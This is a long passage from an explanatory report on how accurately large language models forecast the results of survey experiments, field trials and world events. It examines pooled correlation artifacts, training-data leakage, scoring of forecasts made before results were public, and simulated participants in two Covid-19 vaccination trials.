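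People in the chatbot group could have done much better by copying GPT-4's forecasts, which had a median squared error of 0.09, well under half that of the group's revised forecasts. How much a good model helps an adviser evidently depends on how the adviser uses it.

### How a high correlation can hide a bad ranking

Before using the chatbot, the people in that group made forecasts whose average correlated with the results at 0.92, higher than for GPT-4 or the 119 researchers. But the mean squared error of this average was 0.13, more than four times GPT-4's. Lippert and colleagues explain that the high correlations for GPT-4 and the researchers came largely from differences between the six ratings, because gender made unexpectedly little difference. Someone who knew roughly how anger changes each impression could therefore achieve a very high correlation while being wrong about gender, the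 main point of the experiment. The researchers were wrong about gender, expecting much more bias against angry women than the experiment found.

The same thing can happen when a scorer pools effects from many studies. In this invented example, three experiments each test three messages, and a model forecasts the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome of the experiment | Forecasts for messages 1, 2, 3 | Results for messages 1, 2, 3 |
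|---|---|---|
| Knowing about a new law | 12, 11, 10 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Supporting the law | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Intending to vote | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation is 0.92. Within each experiment it is −1, because the model ranks the messages in exactly the reverse order. The overall correlation is high only because the model correctly predicts that it is easier to inform people than to get them to vote. Counting correctly ordered pairs has the same weakness. The model orders 27 of the 36 possible pairs of messages correctly, or 75%, but each of the nine pairs it gets wrong compares two messages from the same experiment. Those are the only comparisons that matter to someone choosing a message for a particular purpose.

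A simple formula shows how much the differences between experiments can contribute. Let B be the share of the variance that lies between experiments, and suppose that B is the same for forecasts and results. Then

pooled correlation = B × (correlation between experiment averages) + (1 − B) × (correlation within experiments)

In the example, B is about 0.96, so the pooled correlation is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92. If B were 0.8, a model that predicts the experiment averages perfectly but has a correlation of only 0.25 within experiments would have a pooled correlation of 0.85. So would a model with a correlation of 0.90 between experiments and 0.65 within them, though the second model would be far more useful for choosing between messages.

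The wording of the outcomes can inflate the pooled correlation further. If half the experiments measure support for a policy and half measure opposition, effective messages will have positive effects in one half and negative effects in the other. A model that gets only the signs right will then have a high correlation.

The correlation of 0.85 across studies isn't enough to determine whether GPT-4 ranked messages well or badly within each of the 70 survey experiments. Megastudies are closer to the decision a funder faces, and a correlation calculated within one isn't raised by differences between outcomes. We should expect lower correlations there even from a good forecaster, partly because the treatments often have similar effects. Pooled experts did no better than GPT-4 on the megastudies, which suggests that the task is hard for everyone.

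The number of effects can also make a test look bigger than it is. The main archive has 469 effects from only 70 experiments, about seven each. Effects from the same experiment often share a comparison group, so chance variation in that group shifts all their estimates in the same direction. They may also share a topic on which the model predicts well or badly. A researcher calculating the uncertainty in a score should therefore treat each experiment, rather than each effect, as an independent test.

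### Choosing among three conclusions

Survey experiments leave out most of what governments do, such as paying people, training them or changing the rules for a benefit. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers field experiments, which measure behaviour in real settings. It draws on 276 papers published in leading economics journals from 2000 to 2024, on subjects such as hiring discrimination, incentives in schools and household finance.

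Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions. The researchers discarded 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper, leaving 1,261. For each of these, Claude wrote two alternatives, one with the relationship reversed and one with no relationship. For example, one true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce quarterly employment rates, so the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. The researchers then gave OpenAI's models the design and the three options in random order, and had them pick one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

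GPT-4o picked the true conclusion 78% of the time when first prompted to think about the decisive factors, and 75% without that step. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored 68% with the step and 61% without it, both well above the 33% expected from random guessing.

Choosing among offered conclusions is much easier than forecasting the size of an effect. The options show which outcome mattered to the researchers and limit the model to three answers. The model can also guess well without knowing much about the programme, because economists usually test programmes they have some reason to expect will work, and journals prefer to publish studies that find effects. Always choosing the direction the programme's designers hoped for would probably score well above 33%, so it would be a more informative baseline than random choice.

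The format also doesn't test whether a model can predict the size of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A model that predicted a 1% rise and one that predicted a 100% rise would both be marked correct. In the earlier school example, the model would be marked correct on programme A even though its forecast was far too high.

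Testing a model mostly on real effects also reveals little about whether it can recognise a programme that has no effect. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues used simulations to replicate 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in humans.

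Those two figures could make a model useless for screening ideas. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed programmes would show a significant effect in a human trial. A model with both of Cui's upper figures would approve about 24 of those 30 and about 58 of the other 70. Only 30% of the programmes it approved would then succeed, which is no better than choosing at random. (The two upper figures may come from different models, so this is a bad case and not a typical one.)

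GPT-4o was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. In these two groups combined, it was wrong on about one in five conclusions, so asking it again is a poor way to check an answer.

It would help to know in advance which conclusions belong to that fifth. Chen and colleagues name ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas as difficult subjects, but their evidence is fairly weak. In their regressions, no subject alone had a significant effect on accuracy, and some subjects mattered only in combination with a conclusion's positive or negative tone. For example, GPT-4o was more accurate on conclusions about ethnicity when the tone was positive, at least without the extra reasoning step. With that step, which gave the best overall accuracy, subject and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation. Cui and colleagues found a much bigger difference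 in psychology and management, where the share of main effects that the simulations reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

### When the results are in the training data

All these tests share the problem of leakage. Models learn from journal articles, working papers, press releases and news stories, any of which may state a result that the model is later asked to predict. Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with results it has never seen, but it has memorized the results of 40% of the experiments in the test and repeats them exactly. If the memorized experiments are otherwise like the rest, its overall correlation will be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An official who relied on that figure would overestimate the model's accuracy on a proposed programme, which has no published result to memorize.

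Models can memorize numbers precisely. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, cites a test in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 stock index to within 1% for dates covered by its training data. Its errors "explode" for later dates. Few trials are as widely reported as the stock market, so this test doesn't show how precisely models typically recall the results of social programme trials.

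*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines a model whose developers had trained it on individual answers from a large collection of social science experiments. The model's average answers to survey questions had a correlation of 0.905 with people's averages in the experiments used for training, but only 0.496 in experiments the developers had held back. These correlations are for answers, not treatment effects, and deliberate training on a dataset affects a model more than a passing mention in a news story does. Even so, anyone who saw only the higher figure would greatly overestimate how well the model predicts answers in experiments it was not trained on.

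Accuracy also fell on unpublished studies in a test of food-policy predictions. Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, gave GPT-3.5 extra training on published experiments about food choices and waste. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 79% of the published results left out of that training. On 12 experiments that were still unpublished, it was correct 55% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer.

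Leakage is one possible explanation, since GPT-3.5's original training data could have included the published papers. Kaiser and colleagues suggest another, that two of the new experiments used money as an incentive and the training set had few such experiments. The sample is also small enough that a forecaster who is right 79% of the time would get seven or fewer out of 12 about 9% of the time.

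### How researchers test for leakage

One way to check whether a model has already seen a study is to question it about the study. Lippert and colleagues gave GPT-4 five of the six traits from the anger experiment and asked it to add another, and it never supplied the missing one. They also asked it for recent publications on the subject, and it never listed the experiment. The chatbot also didn't mention the experiment to any of the people who used it in Auckland. These checks can catch a model that has memorized a paper, but passing them doesn't prove that the model never saw it. The dates are better evidence that GPT-4 hadn't seen the results. Its training data ended in September 2021, and the results were still unpublished when Lippert and colleagues collected the forecasts in 2023.

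The researchers knew the results when they wrote the prompt, which can cause a different kind of leakage. Anyone who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose predictions best match the results has passed information about those results to the model, even if the model has never seen them. Lippert and colleagues tried to limit this by committing to a single prompt.

Researchers in finance have developed more direct tests. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how strongly a model recalls each company and period, then checks whether its forecasts are better where recall is stronger. Forecasts of company investment were better, but only for periods before the model's knowledge cutoff, as memorization would produce. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over the period that only GPT-4o's training data cover. It also benchmarks the real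 forecasts against a portfolio built purely from what the model remembers of past currency returns. Researchers could do the same with trials by asking a model to recall each study's result and giving it credit only for accuracy beyond what it recalls.

The simplest way to check for memorization is to score separately the experiments whose results became public after the model's training cutoff. If the good scores came from memory, they should fall sharply for those experiments. In the *Nature* paper, the correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or publicly posted by GPT-4's cutoff. In the 2024 version, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.85 overall. The two sets contain different experiments, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at predicting results it had never seen. But the high correlation for unpublished studies is good evidence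 that memory doesn't explain most of GPT-4's success with survey experiments.

That check should use the date when results were first publicly posted, rather than the journal's publication date. Chen and colleagues tested for memorization using papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The model was more accurate on those papers than on papers from any other year. But economists usually circulate working papers long before a journal accepts them, often by years, so many of the 2024 results were probably online well before the cutoff.

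Even a new result may be easy to guess from older ones. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, made by people alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader. The simulations agreed with the human results in all three individual experiments and had the right direction in five of six group comparisons. The human results came out in 2022, so they could have been in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o might have predicted some of them anyway, because one of the experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses, an idea that psychologists have studied for decades. Using that earlier research is fair, and a human expert would do it too, but success on such a question is much weaker evidence that a model can predict the effects of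 a programme with no close precedent.

Few tests have dealt with leakage this carefully. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, in which only the 2024 version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' work tested predictions on new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't use a model's accuracy on known experiments to estimate its accuracy on new ones if its training data included some of the known ones. For narrow questions, they describe a way around this. A researcher lists every version of an experiment that matters, such as a bargaining game with different numbers of players and different stakes, and runs a random sample of the versions with people. The researcher then uses some of the results to help choose the prompt and the rest to estimate the model's accuracy across the whole list. This works even if the model has memorized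 some versions, but the estimate applies only to the list.

Testing on completed experiments therefore works best for models that few people still use. GPT-4 could be tested fairly because its training stopped before many of the results appeared, while the training data of current models can include both the experiments and the papers about predicting them. Hewitt made a similar point in an interview for *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), adding that newer models can also search the web. Hewitt suggested that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. They would have to keep adding new studies, since each one stops being a fair test for later models once its results are public.

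## AI forecasts made before the results were public

Economists often register a trial years before they report what it found, so results that are newer than a model's training data keep arriving. Vivalt collected papers whose results first came out in 2026 and had six models forecast them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is far newer than the GPT-4 of the *Nature* study. (Strictly speaking, most of the papers were already out when the models answered. What counts is that the models' knowledge ended earlier.)

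### From a registration to a scored forecast

Of the 36 papers in the final sample, 33 have plans filed in the American Economic Association's trial registry and three have plans on the Open Science Framework, a site open to researchers in any field. Vivalt drew the questions only from these registrations and the analysis plans attached to them, so the wording of a question couldn't hint at the finding. One question is how being in any of eight pricing groups, rather than the control group, would change the chance that a shop's visitors buy something.

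The models answered without web access or other tools. Vivalt matched the questions to the reported results without using the forecasts, then converted the forecasts and results to standard deviation (SD) units. Vivalt excluded a question if the paper didn't report a close enough match or if the result couldn't be converted, and removed every paper with a result that might have become public too early. This left 1,459 questions.

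Each model is tested only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, so newer models have fewer papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 have cutoffs in 2024 or 2025 and could be tested on all 36 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 have cutoffs in January 2026 and are tested on the 32 papers released from February 2026 on. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, which leaves 21 papers with 862 questions.

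The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), with each paper counting equally. The rule in the last row forecasts the average effect in the other papers. It is slightly more sophisticated than always forecasting zero because it takes into account how large effects tend to be, though it uses no information about the study being forecast.

| Forecaster | From January (36 papers) | From February (32 papers) | From May (21 papers) |
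|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.021 |
| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.035 |

Every model beat both rules on every set of papers. On the newest papers, Astra's MSE was 0.0213, 47% below the 0.0400 for always forecasting zero and 39% below the 0.0348 for forecasting the mean of the other papers. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models had such similar errors that an official would gain little by switching between them. A third rule, which forecasts each study from past trials of the same kind of programme in Vivalt's 2020 collection, also had larger errors than the models, but on different studies.

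### How large the errors are in practice

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, so about half its forecasts missed the reported effect by less than that. For an outcome that half of people achieve, such as finding a job within a year, 0.053 SD is about 2.7 percentage points, and for one that a tenth achieve, it is about 1.6 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a tutoring programme that raises scores by 0.40 SD, but it is about half the effect of a programme that raises them by 0.10 SD.

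The mean absolute error was 0.098 SD, nearly twice the median, so a minority of forecasts missed by much more.

Some of the error comes from sampling noise in the trials. Vivalt could subtract this noise for the 538 questions with standard errors, which come from 19 of Astra's 21 papers. On those questions, the subtraction lowers Astra's MSE from 0.0236 to 0.015, so noise accounted for more than a third of it. It also lowers the always-zero rule's MSE from 0.0474 to about 0.039. Astra's MSE against the true effects was therefore roughly 60% lower than the rule's.

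An MSE of 0.015 equals the squared standard error of a simple trial with about 270 people, so a forecast from Astra gives an official roughly as much information as a small pilot. That still leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a programme is worth its price if it raises an outcome by at least 0.10 SD, and Astra forecasts 0.20 SD. Astra's typical error is 0.12 SD (the square root of 0.015), so if its errors are normally distributed, there is about a one in five chance that the true effect is below 0.10 SD.

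Asking the model again barely improves its forecasts, whereas a pilot becomes more precise as more people join. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, Astra's forecasts changed by only 0.011 SD on average, and its MSE fell from 0.0213 to 0.0207. Two other prompts, one asking for similar studies in the literature and one for a mixture of scenarios, didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

### Calibration of sizes and intervals

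The slopes for predicting results from forecasts were about 0.86 to 0.90, so the models overstated effects slightly, but far less than GPT-4's simulations did in the *Nature* study. A researcher who plans a trial for an effect of 0.20 SD when the true effect is 0.18 SD needs only about a quarter more people than planned.

Most models' 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the reported effects. The figures for five models ranged from 74.7% to 82.9%, and none differed significantly from 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, which is significantly below 80%. An official using GPT-5.1 would see about one result in three fall outside the stated range, instead of the expected one in five. With 21 to 36 papers, the test can't distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 80%.

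Vivalt also sorted the questions into five groups by the width of the interval. Errors generally grew with width, so a model's stated uncertainty gives some indication of which forecasts to trust. Confidence was a less useful guide among human forecasters on the prediction platform, where the more confident people were less accurate. That finding compares people with one another, while Vivalt compares one model's answers to different questions. Vivalt suggests running trials where the models are unsure and where the answer could change a decision.

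The models have to allow for noise in the trial, so they should give a wide interval to a study with few participants even if its true effect is easy to guess. A wide interval therefore doesn't always mean that the programme is poorly understood. A ministry looking for gaps in knowledge could ask for an interval around the true effect instead, but no trial can check that interval directly.

### Whether the models had seen the results

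Because findings often circulate before a paper does, Vivalt searched for early disclosures in companion papers, conference and seminar abstracts, authors' websites and CVs, and the media. At least seven studies failed this check. One study's results had appeared in presentation slides, another's had appeared in a programme report, and an author of a third had described a finding to the media without naming the experiment. Vivalt dropped the whole paper even if only some of its results had been disclosed.

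The models also had to report whether they recalled any result they were forecasting. They recalled none from the 39 papers that passed the search, three of which had no usable forecasting questions. They did recall results from papers that Vivalt had excluded for early disclosure, which suggests that asking the models about recall can detect leaked results.

If a model had seen some of the results, its forecasts for those papers should be suspiciously accurate. Vivalt therefore removed each model's best-forecast paper, then the next best, and so on until about half the papers were gone, recalculating the mean of the other papers each time. Every model's MSE stayed below that benchmark's. The test is strict because it discards accurate forecasts that didn't depend on leaks along with any that did. But it is less strict than it looks, because the papers that a model forecasts best are probably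 often those with small effects, which the benchmark forecasts well too, so removing them raises the MSE of both.

GPT-5.1 provides better evidence that the forecasts did not rely on memorized results. Its knowledge ends in September 2024, 19 months before the earliest of the 21 newest papers, and its MSE was still a quarter lower than that of always forecasting zero. Astra's noise-corrected MSE is also well above zero, whereas a model that had memorized all the results would have a negative one. Neither fact rules out a leak in one or two papers.

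The plans sometimes contained strong hints about the results. The plan for a study of nursing-home admissions, for example, included pilot findings of racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how the homes responded. Three papers with pilot findings account for 611 of Astra's 862 questions. Without them, Astra's MSE is 0.023, against 0.044 for always forecasting zero. Vivalt also tried removing every paper whose plan had contained pilot findings, made-up example results, or statistics from the main study that Vivalt had to delete. On the remaining 16 papers, the MSE was 0.025 for Astra and 0.049 for always forecasting zero, so Astra's error was still about half as large. Officials often have pilot results as well, and it is fair to let a model use them. But Astra's accuracy on these questions may not carry over to a proposal that nobody has piloted.

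### A small and uneven set of papers

With only 21 papers, one that Astra forecast badly can noticeably change its mean squared error. Vivalt recalculated this error with each paper left out in turn and got values from 0.018 to 0.022. The lowest value implies that one paper contributes about a fifth of Astra's total squared error.

In the largest sample, the comparison with always predicting zero depends heavily on four papers released in January. The always-zero rule has an MSE of 0.086 with them and 0.054 without them, which implies that their effects were typically near 0.6 SD, enormous for a social programme. GPT-5.5 evidently predicted large effects for these papers. Its average MSE on them is about 0.03, against 0.34 for zero, and they account for about two thirds of its advantage over zero across all 36 papers. GPT-5.1 did almost as well on them, so a leak in the year before their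 release is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's accuracy. Funders would want a model to recognise unusually effective programmes, but four papers are weak evidence that models can do so reliably.

The effects in the newer papers are smaller, which makes small errors easier to achieve, so Astra's advantage over the zero rule matters more than its median error. Astra's MSE is 47% lower than the zero rule's when every paper counts equally, and 36% lower (0.0162 against 0.0255) when every question counts equally.

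Many of the questions also have little to do with choosing a social programme. The most questions in Astra's test, 319, come from an experiment with newspaper subscriptions during a Brazilian election. The nursing-home study is next with 275. It is an audit in which researchers vary applicants' details to see whether homes treat them differently, so the "treatment effect" measures discrimination, not the effect of a programme that a government could fund. Other papers, such as one on AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, are closer to a ministry's concerns, but that paper supplies only 15 questions. Weighting papers equally keeps the two largest from dominating the score, but a paper with one question then counts as much as one with 319.

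Two of the 36 papers don't report randomized trials. One studies school phone bans, using schools that adopted lockable pouches, and the other studies rules that stop people from buying sugary drinks with US food benefits. Their results could be biased in ways that trial results are not, so a forecast that matches them isn't necessarily right. The phone study came out too early to be in Astra's test. Leaving out the drinks study only changes Astra's MSE from 0.021 to 0.022.

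Vivalt included only studies with well-documented plans and acknowledges that these may be the easiest to forecast. Models tended to do better when the plan was longer, although the pattern varied between models and types of plan. Vivalt suggests that researchers could get better forecasts by describing their studies more fully. But long plans may come from careful teams testing well-understood programmes, in which case a longer description wouldn't help. Either way, an official with a two-paragraph proposal should expect larger errors than Vivalt found.

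### Knowing the programme or only its setting

A low average error, like a high pooled correlation, can come mostly from knowing the setting. The outcome, the participants and the length of the study limit which results are plausible, regardless of the programme being tested.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much knowing the treatment improves forecasts of medical trials. Models read each trial's registered plan and forecast the difference between the treatment and comparison groups, first with the treatment named and then with everything that identified it removed. On 878 comparisons from 655 trials, the mean squared error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was 57% lower than that of a rule that always forecasts the average effect when the treatment was named, and 46% lower when it was hidden. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore came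 from information about the disease, outcome and trial design. Naming the treatment reduced the remaining error by only a fifth, and by about 8% for two weaker models, which could be chance.

The true share is probably larger, because the rest of a plan gives clues to the treatment. A model could name the right class of drug from the censored text 45% of the time. Sonnet 5 also clearly used the information about the treatment when it was available, since its forecast changed sign in 86% of cases after Koyun swapped the two groups.

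Some of the results could have been in Sonnet 5's training data. To rule this out, Koyun looked at 217 comparisons from trials completed after the December 2023 cutoff of an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Naming the treatment reduced that model's error by 1%, with a 95% interval from −10% to 12%, so it remains unclear whether naming the treatment improves forecasts of results that can't have been in the training data. Hiding the programme in Vivalt's questions would be a simple way to test the same thing for economics. If the forecasts hardly got worse, they would be of little use for ranking programmes with the same goal, however small their average error.

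### AI and people on world events

Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, AI forecasts may still be better than "less well-informed and biased individual beliefs". That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it because it has no human forecasts for the same questions.

People and AI have competed much more directly at forecasting world events, such as elections, prices and wars, and in 2025 people were still ahead. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models recent news and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and even the best were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* also found superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) ahead of AI by 0.017 Brier points. It projected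 that AI would catch up around November 2026.

AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human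 forecasts in the fall.

Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time, before the results are public. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best people are still very hard to beat individually, as four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot held first place in a separate tournament, the Metaculus Cup, on August 20.

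Much of the leading systems' success comes from search. Cassi's system looks up current information and combines several models, while Vivalt's models had only a registration and what they had learned in training. Models without search do poorly at forecasting world events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 prediction-market questions. On questions settled from mid-2025 on, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.192, only 11% better than the 0.216 earned by forecasting the same base rate for every question.

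The same model, also without search, had an MSE 44% lower on Vivalt's newest papers than always forecasting zero would have. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a single yes-or-no event involves more luck than an average over many people. The contrast still makes sense, because whether a government falls next month depends on recent news, while a trial's result depends more on its design and on how people usually behave, both of which older research can cover. Results on world events could therefore understate how well a model can predict the effects of programmes, though they could also overstate it.

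### Why forecasting events differs from forecasting effects

A forecaster can predict events very well from what tends to occur together, without knowing what causes what, but an official asking about a policy needs to know what the policy would cause. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example of how much the two can differ in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than a billion dollars. The model's estimate was 62% if US lawmakers paused the training of the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2026, and 8% if they did not.

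Opus 5 put the chance of a pause at 1.5%. According to its reasoning, lawmakers would pass one so quickly only after a great shock, and that shock, rather than the pause, might involve a disaster. This is a sensible answer to the question as worded, but an official who read the two numbers as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that pausing makes disasters more likely.

Vivalt's models could forecast the difference between two groups in a randomized trial without accounting for why one group got the programme. If an official asks what will happen to test scores "if the district adopts tutoring", the reason for adoption matters. Districts may adopt tutoring because their scores are falling, so a forecast could mix the effect of tutoring with the decline that prompted it.

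Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier on questions that begin with "if" and found them significantly less accurate on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. They were working on a new benchmark.

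Outside of trials, such forecasts are difficult to score, because we can't observe what would have happened under a different choice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilizations. The researchers save a game, change one thing, play on, and compare the forecasts with what happens. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions. When the researchers turned one civilization into a republic and told the model, its score was 0.360, worse than saying 50% every time. When they used conditional wording but changed nothing in the game, its score was 0.165, so the phrasing alone does not explain the worse result.

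In October, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with the same game, covering eleven models and 475 game worlds, with changes such as extra money or a different attitude towards a neighbour. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they predicted the sizes poorly. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and always predicting no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3. Randomness in the game limits even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39, but it can't explain negative scores. The models overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebo changes that did almost nothing as for real ones, so a policy adviser with the same tendency would predict effects even for programmes that have almost none.

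Vivalt's models did beat the no-effect rule. A likely reason is that their training data includes decades of research on schooling, job search and persuasion, but little on the effects of editing a saved game of Freeciv. If so, their advantage may shrink for programmes without close precedents.

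## Simulated participants in single field trials

A model that beats the no-effect rule on average can still be badly wrong about the one programme an official has to decide on, and the average doesn't show which programmes it gets wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines just two trials in detail. Both aimed to get people vaccinated against Covid-19 and measured vaccination from official records rather than survey answers.

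### Two vaccination trials

The Swedish trial covered 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 in 2021. Researchers offered one random group 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. Three other groups got a nudge, such as a quiz with information about vaccines, and a fifth group got no reminders. The researchers measured whether each person got a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible.

The trial in Ghana randomly assigned videos by village. In February 2022, participants in 234 rural villages watched a 45-second video containing a health message, an offer of about $3 or about $10 for getting vaccinated within six weeks, or unrelated placebo material.

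Batistoni and colleagues divided each trial's participants into three parts. A fifth formed the pilot, which stands in for a small trial that researchers might run first. Another fifth formed the labelled sample, whose known outcomes the team later used to correct the models' predictions. The remaining three fifths formed the held-out sample, whose outcomes the team withheld from the models and used to score the predictions. In Ghana, the team assigned each village as a whole to one of the parts.

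The researchers then tested four small and medium-sized open models under four training protocols, which match what an official might have to hand:

- the model as released, with no extra training
- extra training on related studies (87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys)
- extra training on the pilot
- extra training on the related studies and then on the pilot

They also tested GPT-4o, but only as released. For each participant, the model read a description of the trial, the person and the treatment, and estimated the probability that this person would get vaccinated.

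### Predictions without data from the trial

The models did very badly without the pilot. As released, the open models missed the vaccination rate in some arms by as much as 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. Training on related studies removed the largest of these errors, but the four models then estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, compared with 4.7 in the held-out sample. Depending on which model it used, a ministry could have concluded that a small payment greatly increases vaccination or that it reduces it.

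The models reacted far too strongly to the text of the treatment. For three of the four, its wording explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions after training on related studies, but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The related studies also provided poor evidence about how cash incentives affect vaccination. Only two of the cash incentives in those studies came with data on actual vaccinations. One raised vaccination by one point, and the other appeared to lower it by 14 points because of a labelling error that the researchers discovered after the runs. Training on a better set of studies might have produced better forecasts.

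Some predictions were close to the results. One released model had a small error in Sweden, but only because it predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated in every arm, and so almost no effect. GPT-4o put the payment's effect at 4.2 points, the same as the published estimate for the whole trial. Qwen3 32B, an open model, came within about two points of both cash effects in Ghana. GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B were trained after the trials' results came out, so they may have reproduced published results from their training data. Training on a paper doesn't guarantee this, though. Another model, OLMo 2, didn't reproduce the Swedish paper's results even though its public training data include the paper.

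### Copying the pilot

Training on the pilot made the predictions look much better, with over 80% of the predicted vaccination rates now as close to the held-out rates as chance variation allows. But the pilot's own rates, used directly as the forecast, passed the same test in 83% of the Swedish arms and 75% of the Ghanaian ones.

The predicted effects also came from the Swedish pilot, where the vaccination rate was 1.6 points higher with the payment than without it. Models trained on the pilot alone predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points, well below the 4.7 points in the held-out sample.

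Ghana's pilot was less reliable because it had only ten or eleven villages per arm. In the pilot, the $3 offer appeared to raise vaccination by 22.4 points and the $10 offer appeared to lower it by 6.9. In the held-out villages, the offers raised it by 13.3 and 11.2 points. The descriptions given to the models named each village, and the models mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. This didn't help them predict results elsewhere, so their predicted effect for the $3 offer shrank to between 1.8 and 6.6 points in new villages. The smaller predictions improved their scores, because the pilot's estimates were so inaccurate that predicting no effect scored better than using them.

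The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points across five treatments in Sweden and three in Ghana. Ranges cover the four open models.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
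| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect, no model | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error that chance alone would plausibly produce | 3.5 | 14.3 |

In Sweden, none of the models trained on the pilot alone beat the no-effect rule. Some models did better in Ghana or after both kinds of training, but by margins that chance could easily explain.

### What two noisy trials can show

The last row of the table limits what the comparison can show, because the held-out results also contain chance variation. The 95% interval for the Swedish payment runs from roughly 1 to 8 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.9. If the other Swedish treatments had similar standard errors, even a perfect forecaster would typically miss by about 1.9 points. Always forecasting no effect missed by 2.3, so no model could have been expected to do much better than that.

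In Ghana the results depend heavily on which villages are in the sample. The $10 offer raised vaccination by about 11 points in the held-out villages, but the effect fell to about zero when the labelled villages were added. By chance, the held-out villages given that offer had a vaccination rate of 41%, compared with 26% for all villages given that offer in the trial.

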